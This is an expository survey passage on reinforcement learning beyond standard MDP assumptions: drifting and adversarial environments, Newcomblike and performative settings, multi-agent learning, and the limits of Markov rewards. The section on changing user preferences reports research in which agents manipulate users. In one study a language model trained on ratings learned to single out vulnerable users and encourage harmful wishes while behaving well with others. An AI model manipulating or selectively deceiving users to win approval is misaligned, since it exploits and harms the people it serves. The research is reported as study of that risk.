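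For the operator in a slump, a fresh run of the algorithm would try a repair and so reveal that the boom had returned. Short runs detect large changes quickly, and the rarer long runs detect small ones. According to Mao and colleagues, the method achieves regret of order (SAΔ)^(1/3) · H^(5/3) · T^(2/3), whether or not it is given the budget. Their own bound with a known budget has H instead of H^(5/3), which makes it lower by a factor of about 4.6 for episodes of ten steps. They also criticise the method for the memory it needs to maintain so many copies of the algorithm.

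### When an adversary sets the rules

An agent can cope with an adversary who changes only the rewards. If the transition probabilities are fixed and known, and the agent sees the full reward function after each episode, it can calculate what every policy would have earned, including those it did not follow, and give more probability to the better ones. Its regret after T steps, compared with the best of N fixed policies, grows only as √(T log N), multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of an episode. With S states and A actions, there are Aˢ deterministic policies, but the logarithm of that number is only S log A. Later algorithms achieve √T growth even when the agent must learn the fixed transitions and observes only the rewards it receives.

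Regret is now measured against the best fixed policy. An adversary that can make unlimited changes can still make regret grow in proportion to time if it is measured against the best policy for each episode.

Even the easier standard can be impossible to meet when the adversary also controls the transitions. Zhou and colleagues note that if the adversary reacts to the agent and sets both rewards and transitions, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows slower than linearly.

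Changing transitions can make a visible state as useless to a learner as a hidden one, even if the adversary doesn't react to the agent. The 12-digit combination lock was hard to open because nothing showed whether the digits so far were right. Suppose that one of two symbols now shows this after every digit, but that the adversary randomly reassigns the symbols' meanings for each position in every episode. Within an episode, the symbol is a Markov state, and the best fixed policy enters the right combination. But the agent learns nothing from the symbols that it can use in later episodes, so it still has to try half of the combinations on average, whereas it would need at most 120 attempts if the meanings stayed fixed.

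### The cost of updating values after one change

Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed still has to recalculate its values. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied how much computation this takes after the smallest possible change to the transitions, which moves some probability from one next state to another for a single state-action pair. They proved that, in the worst case, keeping an estimate of the starting state's value roughly right takes nearly S × A × H operations per change, averaged over a long series of changes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion operations per change. They concluded that recalculating the values from scratch may be better than updating them.

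Adding a new action is much easier. The amount of computation an update needs depends on the length of the episode and the accuracy required, not on the number of states. A new action can never lower an optimal value, so each value can only rise or stay the same.

The lower bound assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns formulas whose clauses each have at most k variables. Trying every true-or-false assignment to n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, no single improvement to this exponent, such as 2^(0.99n), works for every k. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently produced algorithms that refute SETH (Chukhin, 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent in their running time, for every fixed k, as of order n · log log n / √(log n), which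 eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted two related hypotheses the same month.

Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem therefore no longer rules out a fast update, but the new algorithms don't provide one. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

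A weaker bound can rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which Chukhin describes as still open. The problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector from one list and some vector from the other have no position where both have a 1. The conjecture is that, when the length m of the vectors is a large enough multiple of log n, no algorithm is substantially faster than comparing all n² pairs. An MDP can encode the problem:

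1. The agent chooses a vector from the first list, and chance picks one of its m positions.
2. The agent earns 0 if both the chosen vector and the current vector from the second list have a 1 there. Otherwise it earns 1.
3. The best choice is worth exactly 1 if some vector in the first list fits the current one, and at most 1 − 1/m if none does.
4. Moving on to the next vector in the second list changes at most m rewards, so going through the whole list takes at most nm changes.

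If each update took only n^0.9 steps, this would solve the problem in about n^1.9 steps, apart from the small factor m, and refute the conjecture. So under that conjecture, updating the value still takes time almost proportional to the number of states. However, this version requires an accuracy of about 1/(2m), while Papadimitriou and Peng's bound applied even to rough estimates. Their stronger result depends on a theorem about approximate set overlaps, which was derived from SETH and would need a new derivation. Some other results have survived this way. For example, *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that earlier lower bounds for attention, a component of language models, follow directly from the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

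### Neural networks that stop learning

Unlike a table, which can always learn new values as easily as it learned the old ones, a neural network may become less able to learn from new data after long training on earlier data. This decline is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it had learned.

One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the environment changes so that the sum is negative for every input that now occurs, the unit always outputs 0. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the output, so training leaves the weights as they are, and the unit keeps outputting 0 unless its inputs change again. After many changes in the environment, a network may have few units left whose weights training can still adjust.

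Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using long series of image classification tasks and reinforcement learning problems. Standard methods gradually got worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

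Deep RL can have trouble with changing data even in a stationary environment, because the data an agent collects change as its policy improves. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can rely too heavily on their earliest experience. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the stored data improved the agents' performance. By contrast, restarts in the theory of drifting environments discard data that are out of date. An agent with a neural network in a changing environment may need both to reset part of its network and to discard old data.

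## Environments that respond to the policy

In an MDP, the next state and the reward depend on the agent's action, not on the policy behind it. This assumption fails when other people or programs know, or can guess, how the agent tends to act.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests a careful and an aggressive driving style, choosing one at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style a car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The careful style presumably does better, because it prevents enough accidents to make up for slower journeys. But once thousands of careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting in front of them. Journeys then take much longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit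 disappears. The test measured the value of careful driving for cars that were careful half the time, so it overestimated the value for cars that are always careful.

Bell and colleagues model environments that respond to the policy as Newcomblike decision processes. These modify MDPs by letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the agent's whole policy π, written P(s′ | s, a, π) and R(s, a, π). An agent that updates its policy therefore changes the probabilities it is trying to learn, even though the environment's rules do not change by themselves.

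### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random choices will turn out. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the closed box is full with probability p:

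| Chance of taking one box | Average from taking one | Average from taking both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 1,000 more than taking one. A value learner estimates the Q-value of each action and favours the action with the highest. If its estimates match its current policy, it compares actions within a row, so it takes both boxes more and more often, which moves it up the table. If its policy settles, it ends with 1,000, while a program that always takes one box gets 1,000,000.

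Some versions of Newcomb's problem are ordinary MDPs. If the predictor foresees the action itself with 90% accuracy, regardless of the policy, then taking one box earns 900,000 on average and taking both earns 101,000, so Q-learning learns to take one. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, the designer can add that choice to the state. Taking both boxes then gains 1,000 immediately but loses 1,000,000 in the next round, so taking one is optimal for any discount factor above 0.001. Adding information to the state does not help when the environment responds to the current action probabilities, for example because the predictor has read the agent's code.

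### Ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest Q-value available in that state, given that the agent follows this policy. An agent that follows such a policy and estimates its Q-values correctly will find no action better than the one it takes. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. The idea comes from decision theory, where philosophers disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable.

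In Death in Damascus, a puzzle from 1976, Death knows a traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and gets a reward of 10 for avoiding Death. If the traveller stays with probability p, staying has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) and fleeing has an expected reward of 10p. The expected reward of each action falls as the traveller becomes more likely to take it, so the only ratifiable policy is p = 1/2. This policy also has the highest average reward, which is 5.

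A near-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except when it explores. If it explores a tenth of the time, the city it prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 9. Once its estimates reflect this, it switches its preference, and the values swap. It cannot settle on p = 1/2, because its rule allows only p = 0.9 or p = 0.1. Even if it spends half its days in each city, it earns only 1.8 a day, since Death responds to the current policy and not to the long-run average.

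A softmax learner can mix actions more evenly. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ falls over time. Bell and colleagues simulated this learner on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy is then to flee with probability 2/3, which is also the only ratifiable policy. The learner reliably found this policy when the temperature fell slowly enough.

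Their main theorems are about what a value learner can converge to:

1. If its policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in all states that it visits infinitely often. The learner must become greedy in the limit, and its Q-values must become accurate if the policy converges. Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if they explore for ever, use suitable learning rates, and face a continuous environment, in which a slight change of policy changes outcomes only slightly.
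2. Without endless exploration, the limit need only be weakly ratifiable, which means that all the actions it takes have equal Q-values. An action it never takes may be better. Every deterministic policy passes this test, including taking one box.
3. Every continuous environment has a strongly ratifiable policy.
4. A learner may still be unable to reach it. In an example with three actions, the only ratifiable policy gives them equal probability, but a softmax learner near that policy tends to move away from it. With a falling temperature and the same learning rate for each action, its policy almost surely never converges.

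A ratifiable policy can also perform badly. Suppose an opponent plays rock-paper-scissors with the same probabilities as the agent, and a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. An agent that always plays rock draws every game and averages 0. But this policy is not ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy plays all three moves equally often and averages −3 per game. In simulations of this game, neither softmax nor near-greedy learners converged, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never do.

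Further theorems describe how often near-greedy learners take each action in problems with one state. If these frequencies converge, all actions with a positive limiting frequency must be equally good when the agent always takes them. A learner therefore cannot settle on a mixture of both actions in Newcomb's problem, but it can still take one box almost always. Suppose a learner averages all its past rewards, rarely explores, and starts by taking one box. When it explores taking both, it earns 1,001,000, so it switches. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty, and a single reward of 1,000 pulls the average for taking both below the average for taking one. The learner switches back, and about a thousand more explorations pass before taking both looks better again. Its policy never converges, but the outdated rewards in its averages keep it close to the best policy, which is to take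 one box.

### Comparing whole policies

A more dependable remedy is to compare the rows of the Newcomb table instead of the actions within a row. In a policy-level search, the agent follows one policy long enough to measure its average reward, then tries another. The policy with p = 0.4 earns 400,600 and the one with p = 0.5 earns 500,500, so the agent should raise p. Each trial, however, may take many steps and gives only one noisy estimate of a policy's average reward.

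*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also scores whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models may all be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of possible models without giving each a probability. It calculates each policy's expected reward under the model least favourable to it and chooses the policy with the highest result.

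In their Newcomb test, the open box held 1 and the closed box held either 10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy α, always taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking only the closed box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The simulated agent consistently chose the better policy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule rather than its ability to learn. An agent that calculated the ordinary expected reward of each policy would have made the same choices.

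The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in another test, a choice between two slot machines where the better-paying one might carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of the simulated worlds had this risk, its median regret was 9.6, against 609.6 for a greedy Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the Bayesian agent's estimate was correct, and the infra-Bayesian agent had higher regret because of its caution, 39.6 against 0.4. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear in time.

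### Several agents learning at once

An environment also responds to the policy when it contains another learner. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. If Bob shows heads with a fixed probability of 0.6, Alice has an ordinary one-state MDP in which heads has an expected reward of 0.2 and tails −0.2. But if Bob is also learning, he learns to show tails in response to Alice's preference for heads, and her estimates are soon out of date. Each player's environment changes as the other learns, although the rules stay the same.

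If both start with heads and take turns to switch to the best reply, Bob moves to tails, Alice to tails, Bob to heads and Alice to heads, which brings them back to the start. Small adjustments do not prevent this cycling. Let x be Alice's probability of heads minus her probability of tails, and y the same for Bob. Alice's expected reward is xy and Bob's is −xy. If both adjust at the same time in the direction that raises their own reward, with step size η, then

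x ← x + ηy  and  y ← y − ηx

Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the players spiral away from x = y = 0, where both choose at random. At η = 0.1, their distance from that point doubles in about 140 steps, unless a probability reaches 0 or 1 first.

A Markov game restores fixed rules by including all the players in the model. It has states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b) that depend on everyone's actions, and a reward function for each player. If Bob's policy is fixed and uses only the current state, Alice faces an MDP again, with Bob's choices averaged into the transition probabilities.

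Modelling the problem as a Markov game still doesn't give Alice a single best policy, because her best policy depends on Bob's. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, where each player's policy is optimal given the others'. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random.

When two players have exactly opposed rewards, much of the theory of MDPs carries over. The value of a state to Alice becomes

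V(s) = max_p min_b Σ p(a) [ R(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ]

where p is Alice's mix of actions and b is Bob's reply. Value iteration is still a contraction, as it is for an MDP, so this equation has only one solution.

Other games can have several equilibria of different quality. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose A, for both to choose B, or for each to choose A with probability 1/3 and earn 2/3 on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) treats a version of this game between independent learners as equivalent to Newcomb's problem.

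Even when the players' choices cycle, the averages of those choices may converge. In fictitious play, each player gives the best reply to the other's average past behaviour. Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and Shapley showed in 1964 that they can fail to converge in other games. All these results assume that players try to maximise their own reward. Bell and colleagues doubt that this describes human drivers, who probably do not reason well about rare events such as crashes. Partly for this reason, Bell and colleagues let the environment respond to the policy in any way.

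### Populations that adapt

People adapt their behaviour to what they believe about an algorithm. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment in which 750 people used a music player. Some read that its algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour in this way on real platforms. If a platform changes its algorithm, its old data may therefore no longer predict what users will do.

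Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that respond to the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) distinguishes two goals. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return after the environment has responded to it. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is essentially strong ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is performatively optimal and taking both is performatively stable.

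The gap between a stable policy and the best one can also be small. In Mandal and colleagues' example, an agent takes action A with probability θ and B otherwise. A earns 0.5 − εθ and B earns 0.5 + εθ, so a stable policy always takes B and earns 0.5. But taking A a quarter of the time makes B more valuable and raises the average to 0.5 + ε/8, or 0.525 when ε is 0.2.

Designers often respond to a changed environment by retraining. They deploy a policy, wait for the response, compute the best policy for the new conditions and deploy that. In Death in Damascus, this makes the traveller switch cities for ever. A penalty on extreme policies can stop the switching. If the designer subtracts (λ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²) from the reward, each new policy satisfies

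2pₜ₊₁ − 1 = −(10/λ)(2pₜ − 1)

as long as this gives a probability between 0 and 1. At λ = 20, the distance from p = 1/2 halves each time. Below λ = 10, it grows until the traveller is switching between certainties.

Mandal and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

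Here S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ limit how strongly rewards and transition probabilities respond to a change in the agent's behaviour. With two states, γ = 0.9 and εᵣ = εₚ = 0.01, the condition requires λ to exceed about 40,000. If there are also two actions and rewards of at most 1, the penalty is at least 500,000 and the total reward at most 10, so the penalty almost entirely determines the policy. In a simulated grid world, however, λ = 1 was enough unless the other agents responded too abruptly.

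Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extended the convergence proof to problems with very many states that a limited number of features can describe. Their method also finds a stable policy, which may not be optimal. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithm that provably reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm compares the results of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better ones. The proof requires that the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, that every policy visits every state frequently, and that a bonus for random behaviour is large enough relative to the environment's response. The resulting policy is optimal for reward plus this bonus.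 So far, the evidence that these algorithms work comes from proofs and simulations.

### Users whose preferences change

An agent can also change what its users want, and with it the reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a variable for the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the agent's actions can alter. Including this variable in the state can make the process Markov again, but it does not settle which of the user's successive preferences the agent should satisfy.

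In the main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees gets a reward of −100 by his present standards, and each later one gets 100 by his new standards. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Planning only one step ahead would prevent this but cause other harm. Clickbait gives users a brief thrill and then makes them distrust the recommendations, so a myopic system chooses it and one with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them, including these:

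| What the agent maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's evaluation at each moment | The agent makes the user easier to please |
| The user's initial evaluation | The agent blocks a later change of mind, or helps the user into a career that the user comes to hate |
| The user's final evaluation | Any manipulation counts as good if the user ends up approving |
| The immediate reaction only | The agent ignores delayed harm, as with clickbait |
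| Improvement over doing nothing, by the standards of every preference the user could come to have | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

The results above are theoretical, with toy examples. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a related danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a language model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some users rewarded the model for supporting harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with the rest. Each of these conversations had a single turn, so the model was exploiting users' existing weaknesses rather than gradually changing their preferences. In another setting, the model learned to push undecided users towards harmful actions because those users gave better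 ratings afterwards, but the researchers call that setting unrealistic.

Experiments have measured changes in people's preferences, although the researchers did not train a system to cause them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of political attitudes. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because users continued to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm, so a later change of policy did not return them to their earlier state.

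In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 participants, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

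## Objectives that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Even when the state is visible and the rules are fixed, the goal in an MDP must be a sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Much of the debate is about what the reward may depend on, which the hypothesis does not specify.

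### A goal without a reward

A factory alternates between day and night shifts, and on each shift the operator buys parts from supplier A or supplier B. To keep both suppliers in business, the firm wants to use one by day and the other by night, and either assignment is acceptable. The purchases do not affect which shift comes next.

Let AB be the policy of buying from A by day and from B by night. The firm wants AB or BA, but not AA or BB. If the factory starts with a day shift and γ = 0.9, the day shifts have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, and the night shifts about 4.74, whatever the operator buys. The values of the wanted policies are therefore

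V(AB) = 5.26 × R(day, A) + 4.74 × R(night, B)

V(BA) = 5.26 × R(day, B) + 4.74 × R(night, A)

The sum of these two values contains each of the four rewards once, and so does the sum for the unwanted policies. Hence

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB)

If both wanted policies were better than both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger. Therefore, no reward function can express the firm's goal. Changing the discount factor does not help, because it changes only the weights.

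The firm can work around this in two ways. It can pick one of the wanted policies, say AB, and give a reward of 1 for each purchase that follows it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any deterministic policy that uses only the current state is optimal under some reward. But then the operator can no longer choose freely between AB and BA. Alternatively, the firm can add the last supplier to the state and give a reward of 1 for each switch.

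### Deciding whether a reward exists

The suppliers are a version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward is one that does not depend on earlier history, and they asked whether such rewards can express three kinds of task:

1. A set of acceptable policies, such as AB and BA.
2. A ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
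3. A ranking of runs of a fixed length. For example, the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a halfway point in under twenty.

They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state is only the agent's position.

Whether a reward can express a task can depend on whether the acceptable policies must be equally good or only better than the rest. Suppose the firm accepted AA as well and ruled out only BB. No reward could make the three acceptable policies equally good and BB worse, but a reward of 1 for each purchase from A would put all three above BB.

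Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies that must all be equally good, it works as follows:

1. List every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
2. For each listed policy and each acceptable one, calculate the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
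3. Use linear programming to find rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and every listed policy a value at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible.
4. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time for all three kinds of task, but the designer has to know the transition probabilities. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

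Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases, although the policies that satisfy people's actual goals may be more alike than random ones.

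### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) started from preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories, instead of between policies. They proved that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

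| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The goal ranks any two lotteries or counts them as equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse their order | A limit on average pollution |
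| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, whatever the cost in earnings |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1 | A different supplier for each shift |

The firm prefers to buy from B at night if it bought from A during the day, and from A if it bought from B. The fifth axiom rules out this goal because the factor can weaken a preference but never reverse it.

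With all five axioms, the utility u of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This has the same form as the equations for the value of a policy, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. With only the first four axioms, each whole history still has a utility. The designer can then define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. In that sense the reward hypothesis needs only four axioms, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened.

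Giving up the fifth axiom therefore means giving the agent a memory. Without independence, assigning a number to each history is not enough, because how good an outcome is depends on what else might have happened. Without continuity, the designer needs several numbers in order of priority. Without completeness or transitivity, there is no full ranking for the numbers to represent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

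### Goals that depend on what has happened

A robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on decorations on the floor. It should earn 1 for reaching the office with coffee and nothing for reaching it without, so its position alone does not determine the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents such tasks with a small diagram of stages. The robot starts in stage 0 and moves to stage 1 when it picks up coffee. Reaching the office in stage 1 earns 1 and ends the task, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward. The reward is Markov once the state includes both stage and position, so Q-learning's convergence theorem applies again.

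A reward machine can express loops, sequences and alternatives, but it cannot count without limit because it has a fixed number of stages. For example, it can reward every third delivery, but it cannot reward the agent when one office's lead over another in deliveries received reaches a new high.

Adding the stage to the state makes a goal expressible but not necessarily easy to learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to run back and forth between two points. A standard algorithm given the stage was still no better than random after 30 million steps. Their own method uses each movement to update the estimates for every stage, since the diagram shows what reward the movement would have earned in each. So a coffee robot that reaches the office empty-handed still learns the way there. With this method, the runner averaged about nine laps per 1,000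 steps. With another method, which learned each stage as a separate task, it averaged about six because it reached each point at full speed and overshot.

An ordinary reward machine also needs a program that detects events such as picking up coffee. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes this requirement, and *RM-VLM* (2026) builds the machines from images and everyday-language task descriptions. If event detection is unreliable, the agent may be wrong about which stage of the task it is in, and the stage then becomes a hidden state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses this problem.

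Risk aversion can require memory too. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but an agent that values a total of x at √x prefers the certain 5, which it values at 2.24, to the gamble, which it values at 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, step rewards cannot in general express this caution. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, the total under one is a constant plus a positive multiple of the total under the other, so one total cannot be the square root or logarithm of the other.

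Including the total so far in the state fixes this problem. Without discounting, the reward for each step is then the increase in the square root of the total, so the rewards add up to the square root of the final total. For example, earning 5 gives a reward of 2.24 when the total is 0 and 0.53 when it is 20. For the two-state machine that earns 10, 4 or 0 a day, adding the monthly total and the day of the month increases the number of states from two to as many as 9,060. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports that work from 2025 that adds this kind of running total also allows goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

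One common form of risk aversion needs no running total if the discount factor can vary, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Suppose that earnings are never negative and a total of x is worth 1 − e^(−0.1x). A day with earnings of 10 then has a reward of 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63, and a discount factor of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, which multiplies the value of everything after it. These rewards and discount factors satisfy the equation for u exactly.

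### Goals that depend on averages

Step-by-step rewards cannot express some goals, even when the state includes memory. These goals concern averages over all the runs that could occur, but a state can record only what has happened in the current run.

A machine can run fast, earning 10 a day and emitting 2 units of smoke, or slowly, earning 6 and emitting none. Its permit allows an average of 1 unit a day, so the best policy is to run fast half the time, which earns 8 a day. Subtracting a fixed penalty λ for each unit of smoke does not single out this policy. With the penalty, a fast day is worth 10 − 2λ and a slow one 6, so the agent always runs fast if λ is below 2 and always runs slowly if λ is above 2. At λ = 2 all policies are equally good, including those that break the permit.

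Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. The permit example also shows how a constraint can violate the independence axiom. A slow day is better than a fast day because the fast day exceeds the limit. But when each is mixed equally with a slow day, the fast mix stays within the limit and earns 8, while the slow mix earns 6, so the order reverses.

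The operator could add yesterday's speed to the state and reward alternation. This works, but the designer has to know the solution before writing the reward. Memory is more useful if the limit applies to every run, for example 30 units in any month, because the state can then include the remaining allowance and the model can forbid the fast speed once the allowance is used up.

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward, subject to separate constraints that the expected totals of other rewards reach given thresholds. When the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds an optimal policy, and with n constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. If the policy must be deterministic, for example because random decisions would be hard to justify to customers, even deciding whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

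A learner can adjust the penalty while learning, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. In Szepesvári's small simulation, when the penalty changed faster than the policy, the policy oscillated but slowly settled on the right mixture. When the policy changed faster, it kept swinging between the two extremes. Methods for ordinary rewards are therefore still useful, although the reward they maximise has to keep changing.

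The same difficulty arises with several goals at once. Suppose an agent serves one of two clients each day, the client served gains 1, and the goal is to maximize the worse-off client's expected discounted total. With γ = 0.9, always serving the first client gives the clients 10 and 0, always serving the second gives them 0 and 10, and choosing by a fair coin toss each day gives each an expected 5, so the coin is the best of the three. But if the reward is w₁ for serving the first client and w₂ for serving the second, the coin's expected value is 5w₁ + 5w₂. This is the average of the fixed policies' values, 10w₁ and 10w₂, so no choice of w₁ and w₂ makes the coin better than both.

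Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can replace several only if the goal ranks policies by a weighted sum of the expected totals of those rewards. Apart from special cases, this excludes helping the worst-off, strict priorities, and maximising one total once another has reached a threshold. Their test requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, not only identify the best one. They argue that learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect ones matters. The permit and two-client examples fail even the weaker test of identifying the best policy, since no reward makes the right mixture the only optimal policy.

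*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies a similar distinction to animals. Hunger may make food more important than rest, but a state that includes hunger can account for this change. The paper argues that a survival limit is different, because an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk below a threshold faces a constrained MDP.

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that fixed rewards cannot in general express a wider class of goals, which depend on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. The class includes constrained MDPs and imitating an expert.

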